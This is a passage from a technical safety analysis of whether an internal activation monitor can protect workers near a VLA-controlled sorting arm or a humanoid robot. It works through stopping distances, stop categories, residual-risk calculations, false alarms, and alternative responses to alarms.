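| Other layers stop all but 1 in 2,400 of the remaining errors. | Failure data and tests for each layer | One fault may disable several layers. |

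The 30,000 supervised tasks would take 500 hours, and the developer might have to repeat them after every update of the VLA.

### How far a person walks before the arm stops

The worker may step into the path of a movement that was safe when the policy planned it. With the 400-millisecond steps used in the simulations by Podolinsky and colleagues, a person who comes into view just after the camera takes an image won't appear in the policy's input until the next one. At 1.6 metres per second, the usual walking speed in safety calculations, that person covers 0.64 metres in the meantime, and the 0.12 milliseconds that the probe needs add almost nothing to that distance.

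Then the arm has to brake. Rainbow Robotics' *Stopping Time/Distance* lists about 0.3 seconds and 151 millimetres to stop the base joint of a small arm.

A separate detector can react much faster. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one that finds people in camera images and stops the arm when someone comes too close (*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*). The table compares the longest delays, assuming this detector receives 30 images per second.

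| Stage | Internal monitor | Separate person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | 400 ms | 33 ms |
| Computation | 54 ms | 58 ms |
| Braking | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| Total | 754 ms | 391 ms |
| Distance the person walks | 1.21 m | 0.63 m |

The arm moves too, and if it approaches the person at 1 metre per second, it adds about 0.6 metres to the distance needed with the internal monitor and 0.24 metres with the separate detector. The person would have to start about 1.8 metres away with the internal monitor and 0.9 metres away with the detector. People who share a bench are usually closer than 1.8 metres, so the internal monitor can't protect a worker who suddenly steps in.

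The separate detector also has weaknesses. Its 58-millisecond time is the longest measured in tests, not a proven maximum, although the system stops the arm if a calculation takes too long. The detector also took two seconds to detect a faulty sensor, because its designers wanted it to ignore brief disturbances. A person can walk 3.2 metres in that time, so safety would depend on the system's second, parallel channel.

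Better brakes would not make up for a slow reaction. In an example from *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), an arm moving at 5 metres per second reacts in 4 milliseconds, stops in another 100, and needs a separation of 0.24 metres before any allowance for sensor errors. With the internal monitor's reaction time of 454 milliseconds, the same formula gives 3.2 metres.

Shorter policy steps would reduce the total delay. On the real arm used by Podolinsky and colleagues, a step lasted only about twice as long as the computation. If the computation took the same 54 milliseconds there, a step would last about 110 milliseconds and the total delay would fall to about 460 milliseconds.

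The monitor is more useful when the policy plans a bad movement and the worker stays in place. Its score is ready before the arm starts the new chunk of actions, so the controller can hold the chunk back. But the arm may still be moving from the previous chunk and needs 0.3 seconds to stop, so a timely alarm has to come at least 0.3 seconds before contact. Podolinsky and colleagues counted any alarm up to the first visible mistake as early, so their results can't support the 60% in this argument. The 60% is also optimistic, because they couldn't certify any early-detection target with a false-alarm limit of 10%.

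### A stopped arm can still hurt someone

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 uses power to brake and then cuts it. Category 2 leaves the power on, and the safety system checks that the robot stays still.

The stops available to an alarm depend on the robot and on how the developer connects the alarm to it. According to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), the emergency stop of a UR10e arm is a category 1 stop that keeps to the planned path, while its safeguard stop is category 2. For *Safe physical HRI* (2019), Svarny, Tesar and colleagues wrote software that stopped an arm smoothly when a person came close, but it could only perform a category 2 stop and had no safety rating. An alarm that passes through similar software would have the same limits, however good the monitor is.

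Standing still is usually safe for the sorting arm, except when a hand is trapped between the gripper and the bench, because an arm that holds its position keeps pressing. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 treats such clamping separately from a brief impact, in which the hand can move away. The developer would have to show that the force stays low enough, or that the worker can push the arm back or release it.

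A power cut could also make the arm sag or the gripper drop a heavy part. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition requires robots to hold a safe position when power fails. The edition also defines safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance. Manufacturers of robots without these functions must measure stopping time and distance at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. The developer of the sorting cell can use these measurements as evidence, provided the gripper and parts stay within the tested load.

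### The risk that remains

At 60 tasks an hour, 1 hazardous error in 10,000 tasks comes to 0.006 an hour. If the monitor and brakes stop 60% of them, 0.0024 an hour remain:

60 × 1/10,000 × 0.4 = 0.0024

That is about one every 417 hours, or roughly one every ten working weeks. The target is 0.000001 an hour, so other layers have to reduce the remaining rate by a factor of 2,400.

| Hazardous errors stopped in time | Remaining errors per hour | Further reduction needed |
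|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 6,000-fold |
| 60% | 0.0024 | 2,400-fold |
| 90% | 0.0006 | 600-fold |
| 99% | 0.00006 | 60-fold |

Even if the monitor caught 99% of errors, other layers would have to cut the remaining errors 60-fold. The last column is based on the assumption that those layers work as well on the errors the monitor misses as on the ones it catches. A shared cause of failure, such as a dirty lens, could make that assumption false.

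At a false alarm rate of 10%, the arm stops needlessly about six times an hour, while the monitor catches a hazardous error about once in 278 hours. That makes roughly 1,700 needless stops for each hazardous error caught. Some of the other alarms will come from ordinary failures, such as a missed grasp, but the worker will rarely see an alarm that prevented an injury.

### The monitor in three roles

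If the monitor is the safety function, with no other layer behind it, it must miss no more than 1 in 6,000 hazardous errors. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to catch about 18,000 independent errors in time, without missing any. The arm would take around three million hours to produce that many by itself, so the developer would have to stage them. Even then, the argument fails in this role because the monitor would be too slow to protect a worker who steps in.

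When feature monitoring plays a supporting role, the safety case relies mainly on a separate system that stops the arm before a person can reach it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes two ways to do this. Factories usually install a light curtain, which stops the robot when someone crosses it. A system that continuously tracks the person can let the robot keep working with someone only about 0.2 metres away.

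Suppose the worker is within the arm's reach 20% of the time. Suppose also that the separate system fails dangerously once in a million hours, and that a test every 1,000 hours finds any fault. A fault then goes undetected for 500 hours on average, so the system is out of order about 1/2,000 of the time. Without the internal monitor, the remaining risk is

0.006 × 0.2 / 2,000 = 0.0000006 injuries an hour

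This figure already meets the target. The internal monitor would reduce it to 0.00000024, but the claim doesn't depend on that extra margin.

One weakness of the calculation is that it counts only hardware faults in the separate system. If that system also overlooked the worker in 1 of 1,000 cases, the risk would rise to about 0.0000018 an hour and miss the target. The internal monitor would lower it to about 0.0000007, so the developer would need to claim credit for the monitor and show that it doesn't miss the same cases as the separate system.

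The calculation also assumes that hazardous errors are no more common when the worker is nearby, but a sleeve in front of the camera could confuse the policy. If all hazardous errors happened with the worker in reach, the risk from hardware faults alone would be 0.000003 an hour, and the internal monitor would reduce it only to 0.0000012. The developer should therefore run many of the tests with someone reaching across the bench.

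The monitor would help keep the argument up to date mainly by checking that conditions still resemble those in the tests. An eight-hour shift has 480 tasks and about 48 false alarms. If new lighting raised the false-alarm rate to 15%, there would be about 72, and the operator could notice within a day. The alarm rate can't show whether hazardous errors are still rare, though, because if they doubled, the monitor would raise only about one extra alarm every 35 shifts. To show that they are still rare, the developer needs other evidence, such as records of how often the separate system had to stop the arm.

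### A robot that falls when it loses power

Now suppose a humanoid does the sorting and walks between two benches. An arm with working brakes stays still when it loses power. A walking humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance, so cutting their power makes it fall, perhaps onto the worker. The usual safety standards assume a fail-passive machine, meaning one that is safe with the power off. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. A humanoid's safe state is standing still, which requires power, working sensors and working balance software.

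Ding and colleagues studied a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. When someone crosses a light curtain, a safety controller sends the robot a stop command by radio. Engineers can assess everything up to that command with established methods. In a Siemens example for ordinary machines, a pair of switches then cuts the power, with about one dangerous failure in 690 million hours. The humanoid instead relies on balance software on an ordinary computer to carry out the command, and nobody has established that software's failure rate.

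The humanoid also stops more slowly, taking 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. If one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step first, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. Ding and colleagues calculate a worst case of about 1.1 seconds from triggering the light curtain to standstill, during which a person walks 1.8 metres. Their total seems to use the longest measured radio delay, 39 milliseconds, but the system allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. A delay that long would raise the total to about 1.3 seconds and the distance to 2 metres.

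The robot also came to a stable standstill in all 12 trials in which the connection was deliberately interrupted. This is encouraging, but 12 successes would still be plausible if one stop in five ended in a fall.

Whether a humanoid can stop safely depends on its posture and speed when the stop begins. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to predict this from the robot's physical state, not from a policy's activations. Most unsafe stops in their task happened because the upper body hit something while moving into its stopping pose. With a cautious threshold in simulation, the monitor flagged 99.4% of unsafe states but also 38% of safe ones. On a real G1, it correctly classified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. Increasing the floor's friction in simulation reduced its accuracy on unsafe states from 88.8%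 to 74.7%.

Sun and colleagues overstate their result when they argue that more than 99% accuracy on unsafe states satisfies the risk reduction required by safety integrity level 2. The figure comes from simulation, accuracy was lower on the real robot, and an integrity level also requires evidence about hardware faults and software development. Ding and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, conclude more cautiously that such a monitor can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself provide a certifiable argument.

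A robot may already be unable to stop upright when the stop command arrives. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, therefore let the robot choose between stopping upright and going limp in a damped fall. Their stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts that started from unfamiliar movements. In a separate test on familiar movements, the system wrongly approved a stop in 3.9% of the cases where stopping failed. On the unfamiliar movements, a combined version of its two predictors wrongly approved 18.5% of such cases. A real G1 robot failed to stop safely in 28 of 30 attempts during the movement with the highest predicted risk, and in 3 of 30 during the one with the lowest.

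A false alarm therefore mainly delays the arm, but it can make the humanoid fall. Suppose the humanoid has the same internal monitor as the arm and stops at every alarm. If 3.6% of stops end in a fall, six needless stops an hour cause a fall about every five hours, while the monitor catches a hazardous error only every 278 hours. A humanoid that mostly stands at a bench should fall less often when stopped than one interrupted during varied movements. But if a fall is as dangerous as a hazardous error, the monitor reduces risk only when fewer than about 1 stop in 1,700 ends in a fall.

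### Stopping, slowing, asking for help or correcting

An alarm can also trigger a milder response than a stop. The table uses assumed durations of 10 seconds for a stop, 10 seconds for a slowdown, and 2 minutes for a call for help.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost of six needless alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stopping time and distance, and tests that standing still is safe | 1 minute |
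| Slow down | Contact forces at the lower speed for every body part at risk | About 35 seconds |
| Ask for help | How quickly and correctly people respond, with a realistic number of false alarms | 12 minutes of someone's time |
| Correct the policy | Successes and new hazards with and without the correction | Unknown |

Slowing down suits a monitor with many false alarms because the arm keeps working. In a mock shared task, Svarny and colleagues got the best performance when their arm slowed from up to 1 metre per second to 0.42 as a person came close, and stopped only for the person's head. An arm has about 18% as much kinetic energy at the lower speed as at 1 metre per second.

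Contact may still happen, so the developer has to show that it would be mild. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains that the permitted speed depends on the robot's mass and shape and on how much force or pressure the human body can take. ISO 10218 now includes limits for 29 body regions and requires measurements. A sharp metal part can still injure someone within these limits. Slowing down also doesn't correct the policy's error, so the arm should stop if the monitor's score stays high.

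Asking for help can't prevent a collision that is less than a second away, so the arm has to slow down or stop first. Asking makes more sense for problems that develop slowly or that the robot can't solve, such as an unfamiliar part in the tray. A test with attentive volunteers and frequent real failures would overstate how well people respond to these requests. The developer should measure responses after weeks of normal work, when the worker has dismissed hundreds of false alarms.

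Correcting the policy is the most ambitious response. Podolinsky and colleagues paused the VLA after an alarm, nudged the gripper or wrist camera towards the right place, and let the VLA continue. In their examples, a simulated robot put a bowl in the correct compartment and a real arm grasped a mushroom it would otherwise have missed. They present these as demonstrations and didn't measure how often such corrections work.

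These nudges moved the arm from outside the network. A developer could instead change the activations directly, but steering had weak or unpredictable effects for many features in the experiments described earlier. If the monitor uses those activations, its score may also fall just because the correction changed its input, even though the arm is still heading for the worker's hand. The developer therefore needs a separate measure of success, such as the arm's distance from the hand.

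Corrections after false alarms matter even more, because they interfere with tasks that were going well. If 1 needless correction in 1,000 made a good task hazardous, six needless corrections an hour would create 0.006 hazardous errors an hour, as many as the policy made without corrections. A convincing trial would randomly assign alarms to correction or no correction, with a separate safety system active throughout, and count new hazards as well as completed tasks. Until someone has run such a trial on this arm, the developer can use corrections to finish more tasks but shouldn't claim that they make the worker safer.
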